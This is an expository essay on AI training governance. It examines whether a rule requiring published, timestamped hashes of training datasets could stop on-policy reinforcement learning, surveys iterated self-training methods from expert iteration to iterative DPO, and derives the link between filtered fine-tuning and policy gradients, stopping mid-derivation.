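# Repeated rounds of fixed-dataset training as a form of on-policy reinforcement learning

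## Training rounds, datasets fixed in advance, and on-policy reinforcement learning

Developers can improve a language model by training it on its own output. They freeze a copy of the model, sample its attempts at a large set of tasks, score the attempts, and train on a dataset of the good ones. Then they freeze the improved model and repeat the cycle, which is called a round. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, works in much the same way, except that the model producing the attempts keeps changing, often after every small adjustment. The similarity matters for regulation because a rule that forbids the continuous version may still allow training in rounds.

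### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of training

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and so to every complete output. This makes it a policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. A rollout is one complete output sampled from a policy, which may be a single answer for a chatbot but is a long exchange for an agent that repairs software. In the cycle that *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model responds to the task, the environment executes the action and returns an observation, and the next prompt adds the response and the observation to everything so far. The whole trajectory, until the task ends, counts as one rollout.

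A verifier then scores the response. For mathematics problems, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a program that compares the final answer with a reference, treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and gives a binary score. For everyday requests, which have no single right answer, it used a reward model, a second language model that turns each response into a number.

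Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no scores during training. It takes a file of prompts x and outputs y and moves the weights in the direction that raises log π_θ(y|x), the log-probability of each output in the file. In the usual case, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it, people wrote those outputs. Reinforcement learning has a different target, the expected score

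J(θ) = E[r(y)], with y drawn from π_θ.

REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms for this, samples several rollouts and moves the model's weights along the average of (r(y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y|x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and b is a baseline such as the typical score for that prompt. SFT uses the same gradient of the log-probability, but REINFORCE multiplies it by r(y) − b, which is positive for rollouts that score above the baseline and negative for those that score below it. REINFORCE also samples y from the model being trained, whereas SFT takes y from a fixed dataset.

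The term "on-policy" comes from that last difference. Each update changes θ and therefore the distribution that y should be sampled from, so existing rollouts no longer match it exactly. Data from the current policy is on-policy, and data from an older or different policy is off-policy. Algorithms differ in how well they tolerate off-policy data. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against others for the same prompt, assumes rollouts from the current policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, can use pairs from any source. Between these two, many systems correct for slightly old data with the ratio of the probability that the current policy gives a token to the probability that the generating policy gave it. The further this ratio is from 1, the less information the old rollout provides about the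 current policy.

### The rule and what it tests

The rule requires a developer to commit publicly to every training dataset before the run that uses it begins, so that an inspector can confirm that a declared run contains no on-policy reinforcement learning. It singles out this kind of training because of its role in making autonomous agents. Zhang and colleagues call reinforcement learning the critical mechanism for turning abilities such as planning, tool use and memory into robust agentic behaviour, and industrial practice fits that description. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes specialist models for separate domains, each trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO. A government that wanted to allow ordinary fine-tuning but restrict the training of agents would want a test that distinguishes the two.

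The test uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, requires that it be infeasible to find either an input that yields a given new output or two inputs that yield the same output. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset has therefore fixed its content without revealing it.

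For large datasets, a Merkle tree is more convenient. The developer hashes each example, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until only one hash remains, called the Merkle root. Publishing the root commits the developer to the whole dataset. The developer can later prove that an example belongs to the dataset by revealing it along with one neighbouring hash per level of the tree, or about twenty hashes for a million examples. The developer can establish the date with a timestamp. Under the *RFC 3161* protocol (Adams, 2001), a trusted third party provides evidence that a piece of data existed before a particular time.

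Suppose the timestamp on the root precedes the first weight update. A rollout generated halfway through the run depends on weights that only the first half of the run can produce. The developer could not have hashed that rollout beforehand, and cannot add it afterwards without finding a second dataset with the same root. So if the run used only the committed data, it did not train on rollouts from any of its own intermediate policies. To confirm both conditions, an inspector needs separate evidence of what the chips processed and when they started. Even then, the commitment does not rule out reinforcement learning in an earlier, undeclared run whose rollouts the developer recorded and then hashed.

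The published proposals closest to the rule had a different aim. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which designs a system of chip inspections for large training runs, proposes that developers commit to their training batches at the start so that they cannot later forge a history of the run. It lists the fraction of training steps done by reinforcement learning among the properties an inspector could determine, but concedes that it is not obvious how to extend the commitment to online reinforcement learning, since nobody can know the data ahead of time. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) excludes reinforcement learning from its protocol for the same reason. The rule turns this limitation into a prohibition, since nobody may declare a run whose data cannot be stated in advance.

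Because the rule depends on when the data was produced, it also covers some training that isn't reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* replaced a later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own rollouts with another model's token probabilities as the target. The rule would forbid this too, even though distillation needs no verifier.

### Three runs that each pass

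A hypothetical company has a checkpoint C0 and 10,000 programming tasks, each with automatic tests. It samples eight attempts per task from C0, runs the tests on all 80,000 attempts, and keeps those that pass as dataset D1. The company publishes the Merkle root of D1, obtains a timestamp, and fine-tunes C0 on D1 for 500 updates, which yields checkpoint C1. Then it repeats the procedure twice.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
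|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint that generated the dataset | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| Sampling and scoring | 1–2 March | 8–9 March | 15–16 March |
| Timestamp on the Merkle root | 3 March | 10 March | 17 March |
| Training | 4–6 March | 11–13 March | 18–20 March |
| Starting weights | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| Resulting weights | C1 | C2 | C3 |

An inspector who examines run 2 recomputes the root from the files and finds that it matches. The timestamp is 10 March, and training started on 11 March. None of the weights between C1 and C2 existed on 10 March, so D2 can't contain any rollouts from them. Run 2 therefore passes without any cheating, and runs 1 and 3 pass for the same reasons.

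The inspector can see the loop only by comparing the three files and asking where each dataset came from. C0 generated D1, training on D1 produced C1, C1 generated D2, and so on to C3. In each round, a policy acts, a verifier scores the results, training moves the weights towards what scored well, and the new policy acts again. The contents of D2 may not reveal this, because they are tasks and working programs, as in a file of solutions by human programmers. A hash doesn't record provenance, meaning which model, person or process produced each example.

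The first update of run 2 changes C1 using rollouts from C1, so that update is on-policy in the strict sense. Staleness, the number of updates since the generating policy was frozen, starts at 0 and rises to 499 by the last update. The rule as stated sets no minimum length for a run. If the company cut each run to a single update, every update would be on-policy and the sequence would be ordinary reinforcement learning with a published hash before each step. Such a schedule would be very conspicuous, but the rule limits the number of updates between refreshes only to the extent that it limits the number of runs. Published methods with the same basic loop include expert iteration, STaR, ReST, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and iterative DPO.

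Shavit anticipated a similar manoeuvre, in which a developer reports one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights determined by a short seed. This would stop run 2 from starting at C1, but it would also rule out ordinary fine-tuning as a separate run, since fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so a rule meant to leave fine-tuning alone cannot include this requirement unchanged. Choi and colleagues extend their protocol to a developer who receives a sequence of datasets and trains on each before seeing the next, which is what happens in the three runs above.

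### From one dataset to a refresh at every update

Training on a single fixed dataset and continuous reinforcement learning are two ends of a scale with no natural break. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this scale by s, the number of updates between refreshes of the weights that generate the data. When s is infinite, the initial model generates all the data and training is offline. When s = 1, the latest weights generate every batch. Across their experiments they also tried s = 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. Their instruction-following runs lasted 1,500 updates. In a run of that length, a developer who had to commit to every dataset would do so 1,500 times at s = 1, 300 times at s = 5, 150 times at s = 10 and 15 times at s = 100.

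| Updates between refreshes (s) | Datasets to commit to | Staleness within a round |
|---|---|---|
| no refresh | 1 | 0 to 1,499 |
| 500 (the three-run example) | 3 | 0 to 499 |
| 100 | 15 | 0 to 99 |
| 10 | 150 | 0 to 9 |
| 5 | 300 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 0 |

Large training systems are often not at the bottom of this table. Generating rollouts is slow. When Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software repair, generation took 4.5 to 5.7 times as long as the weight updates, even with two to four times as many processors. Developers therefore increasingly run the two stages at once and let generation continue with slightly old weights. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026) exported new weights after every update. The weights that generated their rollouts were still about 3.3 updates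 old when the rollouts arrived, because of the time needed to save, convert and load the weights and then generate text. Over 30 iterations on a maze task, they saw no visible harm compared with a system that alternates the stages, though this was a short trial. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) says that Xiaomi's MiMo team reported using a staleness bound of four in September 2026.

In a series of five-update runs, the data would be two updates old on average, which is fresher than the data in the continuous system of Chikhi and colleagues. That system would surely count as on-policy reinforcement learning for regulatory purposes, so the series should too.

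Still, staleness counted in updates is a rough measure of how far the policy being trained has moved from the one that generated the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, compared two runs that differed only in the number of updates between refreshes. The benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with one update, but with eight it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. The comparison used one algorithm on one model, and they do not treat eight as a general threshold. They also point out that the interval does not determine this distance. A large update moves a policy further than a small one. Even with identical weights, the two policies can assign slightly different probabilities because the generation and training software compute them differently, so exact on-policy training is an idealisation. The KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability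 distribution has moved from another, is closer to what matters than a count of updates, but it is much harder to work out from a published schedule.

Whether the commitment rule works depends on two questions. One, which is empirical and partly mathematical, is how few rounds of fixed-dataset training can recover the effects of on-policy training. If it takes several hundred rounds, a developer would have to publish several hundred datasets in quick succession, and that pattern would reveal the practice. If it takes three or fifteen, the commitments could look like a normal release schedule, and the rule would prevent little of what it is meant to prevent.

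Counting rounds requires knowing which model generated a dataset and which weights a run started from, and a hash provides neither. A limit on the number of rounds must also allow for ordinary development, in which a new model commonly learns from some text that its predecessors produced.

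## How the iterated methods work and how many rounds their developers ran

The published methods differ in which model generates each dataset, which weights each round starts from, how they select outputs and what they do with the rejected ones. Most of their scores date from 2017 to 2024 and come from models far weaker than today's, so they are mainly of historical interest. Developers still use these training loops in 2026, often to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

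### Tree search as the expert

Expert iteration started with the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) combined two ways of choosing a move. A neural network, called the apprentice, gives every legal move a probability almost instantly. A Monte Carlo tree search, called the expert, simulates 10,000 continuations of the game and concentrates on moves that have done well so far. The search is orders of magnitude slower than the network, but it plays better.

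A round begins with the apprentice playing against itself to produce positions. The expert searches from each position s and records n(s,a)/n(s), the fraction of its simulations that tried move a. A new apprentice then trains to predict these fractions, with the loss

−Σ_a [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s),

which is smallest when the network's probabilities match the fractions. The new apprentice also guides the next search, which gives extra weight to moves that the network rates as probable. This guidance matters a great deal. With it, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. A better apprentice therefore makes a better expert, and the next dataset contains better moves.

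The batch version of the algorithm ran for three rounds of 243,000 moves each and reinitialised the network's weights every time. Playing strength rose in every round, and faster than under REINFORCE. Another version generated 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000, so it trained the network ten times as often for the same number of new moves. It did substantially better than the batch version. DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm for AlphaGo Zero, its Go program.

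### Keeping the answers that turn out right

Instead of using tree search, researchers who applied this idea to language models simply sampled answers and kept the correct ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They wanted the model to write a rationale, meaning step-by-step reasoning, before its answer, but their datasets mostly contained only problems and final answers. In each round, the current model is prompted with about ten worked examples and writes one rationale and answer for every problem. A program keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer. The original GPT-J is trained on these with the ordinary SFT loss, and the resulting model generates the next dataset. Zelikman and colleagues describe the loop as an approximation to a policy gradient, the kind of update REINFORCE makes.

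In this loop, a problem the model fails adds nothing to the dataset, so progress ends when the model stops solving new ones. Rationalization addresses this by including the correct answer to each failed problem in the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a rationale that leads to it. If the rationale reaches the answer, the program stores the example without the hint, as though the model had solved the problem unaided. In an experiment on addition, one round with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalization raised the final score from 68.8% to 72.5%.

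The rationales produced by rationalization are not rollouts from the policy trained on them, even though the same weights produced them, because the model might almost never have written them without the hint. A useful provenance record would therefore have to include the prompt as well as the model.

STaR also used far more rounds than any of its successors. The addition experiment reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, 36 rounds raised GPT-J's accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%, and ten more with rationalization raised it to 10.7%. Many of these rounds were very short. By default, the first had 40 weight updates and each later round had 20% more than the one before, until Zelikman and colleagues capped the length at 7,912 updates in the thirtieth round. A developer who followed this schedule would have to commit to dozens of datasets, many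 of them for tiny runs, and an inspector would probably notice this pattern.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in its original form has a single round. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions per question. A program removed those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The researchers then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the remaining solutions together with the human ones. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with training on the human solutions alone.

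The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). About 89 of every 100 solutions it generated were correct, compared with 53 for the smallest model, but its correct solutions contained only 2.78 distinct lists of equations per question, compared with 5.25. A verifier can only select from what a model produces, and most of this model's correct solutions were nearly identical. Pooling solutions from several models helped more, raising the smallest model to 49.3%. Training on such a dataset is hard to count as a particular round, because much of the data comes from models that are neither ancestors nor descendants of the model being trained.

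*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the filtering in repeated rounds, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Its method, ReST-EM, generates 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and keeps at most ten correct ones per problem. The base model trains on these solutions with the SFT loss, and the trained model generates the next dataset. The largest PaLM 2 model scored 41% on the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three.

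Singh and colleagues also tested whether the extra rounds helped. They sampled three times as many solutions from the base model and ran a single round, which gave 40.3%, about 1.6 points less than spreading the sampling over three successive models. That difference is small for one run of each kind, and another of their experiments suggests that such runs are noisy, because training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000.

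On APPS, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, most of the gain came from the first round, and the second lowered the test score. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. APPS has only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH.

The two papers differ on how to obtain more varied data. Zelikman and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature, which makes outputs more diverse, led to more correct answers with bad reasoning and consistently worse models. Singh and colleagues found that rationalization caused the same problem and preferred to sample at a temperature of 0.7. The difference may be due to the models they used, since Zelikman's GPT-J could solve hardly any word problems and Singh's PaLM 2 could solve many.

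### Several runs on one generated dataset

ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), which ReST-EM simplifies, works with graded scores as well as with right and wrong answers. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied it to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, starting from a policy trained on human translations. In the Grow step, the current policy generates many translations of each source sentence, and a reward model scores them. These join the human translations in one dataset. In the Improve step, the policy trains on the examples that score above a threshold. The threshold then rises, for instance from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, and the policy continues training from its current weights on the smaller, higher-scoring subset. Gulcehre and colleagues tried several losses from offline reinforcement learning in this step, but the plain SFT loss raised the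 reward most.

Gulcehre and colleagues ran ReST for at most two Grow steps. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward was 70.9 for the initial policy, 77.8 after one Grow step with four Improve steps, and 83.1 after a second Grow step. On an English–Chinese task, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points. Human raters preferred all the ReST models to the initial policy, but their ratings favoured stopping after one Grow step, even where the reward kept rising. The researchers think the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the translations it started with.

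ReST shows why a limit on runs is different from a limit on rounds. One Grow step with four Improve steps counts as four fine-tuning runs if the developer declares each Improve step separately, or as one run if the developer declares all four together with a schedule of thresholds. In both cases the policy generates data only once, so there is only one refresh.

It isn't possible to tell from a method's name whether it could meet the commitment rule. *ReST-RL* (2025) keeps the reward-based filter but uses it to select partial solutions, from which the model generates new continuations during training. The developer could hash the partial solutions in advance, but not the continuations.

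### Learning from the rejected outputs

SFT on filtered data throws the wrong answers away. Iterative DPO puts them to use. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, began with the chat version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, and the 7,500 or so training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the current model M_t writes 30 solutions per problem, and a program checks the final answers. It then forms up to ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution y⁺ and an incorrect one y⁻. The next model starts from the weights of M_t and trains on these pairs to minimise

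−log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_t(y⁺|x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_t(y⁻|x)] ) − α log π_θ(y⁺|x)/|y⁺|,

where π_t is the policy of M_t, σ is the logistic function and |y⁺| is the length of the correct solution. The first term is the DPO loss. It falls when the new model, compared with M_t, makes the correct solution more probable or the incorrect one less probable. The constant β, here 0.1, scales these changes.

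The last term is the SFT loss on the correct solution, with a weight α of 1. It is included because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two solutions, so that loss can fall even while the correct solution becomes less probable. When Pang and colleagues left out the SFT term, the correct solutions did become less probable, and accuracy after one round was 61.8% instead of 73.1%.

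The developers ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | not run |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | not run |

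Two thirds of the improvement on GSM8K came in the first round, and the fourth added half a point. The gains shrank partly because each training pair needs a wrong answer, and the model gave fewer of them each round. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then to 5,000. In later rounds, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to try to get more errors. Every round used the same problems, so the plateau is weak evidence of how far the method could go with a steady supply of harder ones.

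Other developers of iterative DPO have varied the problems between rounds. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes using a different part of a large collection of mathematics problems in each round, about 160,000 prompts at a time. For a smaller collection, it describes reusing the same prompts in every round until the scores stopped improving significantly. If an inspector could read two committed datasets, repeated prompts would make it obvious that they belong together, but datasets built from separate prompts might have no example in common.

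The training data doesn't have to come entirely from the latest checkpoint. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) ran three rounds and found that a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 51.2% on MATH when the data mixed samples from different sources, compared with 49.5% when it was strictly on-policy. This is one comparison on one model, so it is only weak evidence that mixed data works better.

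In all these experiments the verifier came from outside the model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model score its own answers. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a small seed set of instructions, answers and example evaluations to produce M1. M1 then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and graded every answer out of five using a written rubric. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. Training M1 on these pairs with DPO produced M2, and repeating the procedure with M2 produced M3. The judge and the policy had the same weights, so each round of training also changed the verifier.

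On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, M1 won 9.94% of the comparisons, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%. The second generated dataset raised the win rate almost as much as the first, so the experiment ended before any plateau appeared. The training did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues call this three iterations, but the first is fine-tuning on the seed set, and only the other two used the model's preferences over its own answers. A follow-up, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), also reports three iterations, all of them DPO. Anyone drafting a legal limit on iterations would need to specify which steps count.

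### Restarting from the base model

| Method | Starting weights in each round | Datasets generated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, batch version | new random weights | 3 |
| STaR on GSM8K | original model | 36, then 10 with rationalization |
| RFT | original model | 1 |
| ReST | latest policy | up to 2 |
| ReST-EM on MATH | original model | 3 |
| Iterative DPO on GSM8K | latest policy | 4 |
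| Self-rewarding models | latest policy | 2 |

The middle column matters more for an inspector than it does for the scores. Let D_t be the dataset that the model with weights θ_t generates. A developer who continues from the latest policy computes

θ_{t+1} = Train(θ_t, D_t),

whereas a developer who restarts computes

θ_{t+1} = Train(θ_0, D_t).

With restarts, only the dataset passes from one round to the next. If the company with checkpoints C0 to C3 had worked this way, runs 1, 2 and 3 would all have started from C0. A register listing the hashes of each run's starting and final weights would show three separate fine-tunes of one base model, as if the company had adapted it for three customers. If the company had instead continued from the latest checkpoint, the register would show C1 as the result of run 1 and the start of run 2. With restarts, the company could also delete C1 after generating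 D2, and then only the text in D2 would connect the two runs.

Restarting also undermines any definition of reinforcement learning based on single updates. The first update of run 2 is on-policy if training continues from C1. If training restarts from C0 each time, then strictly speaking even the first update is off-policy from the second round on, because in run 2, for example, C0 learns from rollouts that C1 produced. The score can still rise from round to round, as it did in ReST-EM on MATH.

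Shavit's proposal that every declared run should begin from random weights would not necessarily stop such a loop. Batch expert iteration in Hex reinitialised its network in each round and still improved, because the dataset preserved the gains from earlier rounds. For a large language model, the requirement would be an obstacle mainly because repeating the pre-training in every round would be expensive.

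Developers had ordinary technical reasons for restarting. Zelikman and colleagues did it to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues did it to keep the model close to its base and preserve its other abilities. Singh and colleagues also used one of their smaller models to compare restarting with continuing. The two gave similar scores on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. In that test, at least, a developer who restarted to hide the chain would not have lost any performance.

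In apparent contrast, Pang and colleagues attribute their gains to updating the model, including starting each round from the previous round's model. They base this on two rounds reaching 78.0% on GSM8K, while one round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%. But the second round both used data generated by a better model and continued training from that model. They report no run that trained the original model on the second dataset, so the 3.2-point difference could come from either change.

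### Rounds in production training

Reports on production models also describe small numbers of rounds. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive chat versions. Training used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until the fourth version, then added Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a continuous reinforcement learning method.

Meta stayed with fixed datasets for Llama 3 and ran six rounds of post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Each round combined SFT with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the latest chat model typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt that annotators had collected, and a reward model picked the best one for the SFT data. The model generating the answers was usually the strongest checkpoint from the previous round, though for some tasks Meta used the checkpoint that was best at the relevant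 skill. Later rounds added system prompts, which are instructions that steer the tone and format of the answers. The process follows the same loop as the three-run example, but on an industrial scale and with human-written data mixed in. Meta could have hashed each training run's dataset before the run began.

DeepSeek used a single step of this kind to train R1, the reasoning model it described in *Nature* in 2025. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled from the resulting checkpoint, kept about 600,000 correct and readable reasoning examples, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on this collection, and ran reinforcement learning again. This fine-tuning run would pass the commitment rule, even though its data carried over the gains from the earlier reinforcement learning.

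Research groups in 2026 still use rounds, with or without a later stage of reinforcement learning. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications of what a program should do. They used expert iteration on problems from the competition site Codeforces to enlarge their fine-tuning set to about 19,500 samples, then applied reinforcement learning to 13,637 further tasks. The basic criteria for accepting an output were the same in both stages: it had to compile, pass the tests and satisfy language models acting as judges. A developer who has built such a verifier for one kind of training can reuse it for the other with little extra work.

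Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, ran three rounds, each continuing from the previous one, to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to explain the moves of expert game-playing programs. As in rationalization, the model is given a description of the expert's choice and writes reasoning that would justify it. The filter keeps only reasoning that makes the model more likely to choose the expert's move, which is stricter than checking the final answer. They report the best of the three rounds for every setting, not necessarily the last. They also ran ordinary expert iteration for comparison, but left out reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, partly because, they argue, expert iteration already approximates a coarse form of REINFORCE.

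Developers stop for many reasons, so the frequency of three or four rounds in the literature is weak evidence that three or four are enough. Iterative DPO on GSM8K stopped close to a plateau, but the self-rewarding experiment stopped while scores were still climbing. A company may end its rounds because it has a release date or because no more annotations are due.

The production reports also lack a control arm. Between rounds of Llama 3, Meta changed the data mixture, collected new prompts and human preferences, and used stronger models to build larger datasets. Any of these changes could have improved the next version, whether or not it was trained on the model's own selected answers. To isolate the effect of the loop, Meta would have had to train a second Llama 3 with the same prompts and reward models, but with every answer sampled from the first checkpoint. To learn whether six rounds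 could substitute for continuous reinforcement learning, it would have needed a third model trained with the continuous method.

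## What is proved about filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients

For idealised models, algebra can isolate the effect of the loop, which the production reports cannot do. When a verifier marks each rollout correct or incorrect, SFT on the correct ones starts as policy-gradient reinforcement learning and departs from it as the data gets older. Whether another round helps depends mostly on how well training fits the data and how many rollouts the developer can generate.

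### The first update of a round

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected score J(θ) is then the model's success rate on that prompt. Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ, its gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(y) ∇π_θ(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)], with y drawn from π_θ.

This is the REINFORCE gradient. The baseline b drops out of the average because probabilities sum to 1, so E[∇log π_θ(y)] is zero.

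Now let μ be the frozen policy that generated a dataset, and p its success rate. After filtering, each correct rollout appears with probability μ(y)/p, so the average SFT gradient is

g(θ) = (1/p) E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)], with y drawn from μ.

If training starts from the policy that generated the data, then π_θ = μ and the two expectations are the same. The SFT gradient is then the REINFORCE gradient divided by p, so it points in the same direction. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They conclude from this that if users publish only the outputs that worked, and a developer trains the next model on those, the developer is doing reinforcement learning with an implicit reward.

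With many prompts, the direction matches only if the dataset keeps every correct rollout from the same number of attempts per prompt. A prompt with a low success rate then supplies fewer examples, which cancels the factor 1/p. If the developer keeps the same number of correct answers for every prompt, the factor remains. A prompt that the model solves 2% of the time then gets 25 times as much weight, relative to one that it solves half the time, as it would under REINFORCE. The cap of ten solutions per problem in ReST-EM has a similar but milder effect.

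The match lasts for one update. After that, REINFORCE would sample from the new policy, and recovering its gradient from the old rollouts would require weighting each one by π_θ(y)/μ(y). Ordinary SFT weights them all equally, which is equivalent to running REINFORCE with the reward multiplied by μ(y)/π_θ(y). The implicit reward for a correct answer therefore shrinks as training makes that answer more probable. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this reward grows without limit as the model's probability for an example approaches zero. As a result, SFT keeps pulling the model towards the proportions in the dataset, whereas REINFORCE has no such fixed target.

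Corrêa and colleagues include these weights in a second result, which covers data from earlier models. But in their experiments they pooled successful attempts from all generations, kept the shortest plan for each task and used the ordinary SFT loss, so the equivalence describes that procedure only approximately.

SFT also ignores the incorrect rollouts. This makes no difference on average at the first update, but it matters a lot on old data. The log-probability of a bad rollout can fall without limit, so repeated updates against a fixed set of failures can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the failures as a simple fix that also keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the data, which limits how far the policy can improve before the developer has to sample again.

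### A lower bound that each new dataset tightens

SFT still guarantees something after the first update. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the success rate as an average over the old rollouts:

J(θ) = E_μ[u(y) r(y)], where u(y) = π_θ(y)/μ(y).

This assumes that μ gives some probability to everything π_θ can produce. For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting this gives

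J(θ) ≥ E_μ[r(y) (1 + log π_θ(y) − log μ(y))] = p L(θ) + constant,

where L(θ) is the average log-probability of the correct rollouts and the constant does not depend on θ. L(θ) is exactly what SFT maximises, so SFT raises a floor under the success rate.

The gap between the lower bound and the true success rate is E_μ[r(y)(u − 1 − log u)]. It is zero when the policy equals the one that generated the data, and it grows as training moves the policy away from that one. Collecting a new dataset from the new policy resets u to 1, so the bound equals the success rate again. Qin and Springenberg interpret the ReST methods as repeated optimisation of this bound.

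The bound also guarantees that if a round of training raises L by some amount above its value under μ, the success rate rises by at least p times that amount. This guarantee does not depend on the starting weights, so it also covers a developer who restarts from the base model, provided that the final model gives the correct rollouts a higher average log-probability than the policy that produced them did. However, restarting removes the exact match at the first update from the second round on. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, restarts every SFT iteration from one base checkpoint and adds each iteration's data to the earlier data.

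For hard prompts, the lower bound proves that the model improves but can be far below its true success rate. Suppose p is 0.1 and training fits the correct rollouts perfectly. The true success rate becomes 1, but the lower bound only reaches 0.1 × (1 + log 10), or 0.33. At p = 0.01, it reaches 0.056.

Developers can also tighten the bound without generating a new dataset. Qin and Springenberg weight each example by q(y)/μ(y), where q is a delayed copy of the model being trained. As q approaches the current policy, the update approaches REINFORCE. On 1,000 curated reasoning examples, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems. The examples came from another company's model, whose probabilities they could not compute, so they used their own starting model in place of μ.

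A tighter bound does not always produce a better model. Zhu, Su and colleagues prove that a related method, which weights each example by the model's own probability for it, gives a tighter bound than SFT. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on 10,000 medical questions, this method lowered its average score by 2.2 points, while plain SFT raised it by 2.0. They attribute the drop to the model drifting as training concentrates on a shrinking subset of the examples. With a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, the method raised the average by 10.7 points.

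Both reweighting methods would pass the commitment rule, because the dataset stays fixed and only the weights on its examples change during the run. They bring a single run closer to a policy gradient without refreshing the dataset, but they can't supply a correct answer that the dataset lacks.

### Why one perfect round would be enough

Suppose the developer has unlimited rollouts and SFT fits the filtered data exactly. The new policy is then

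π_1(y) = μ(y) r(y)/p,

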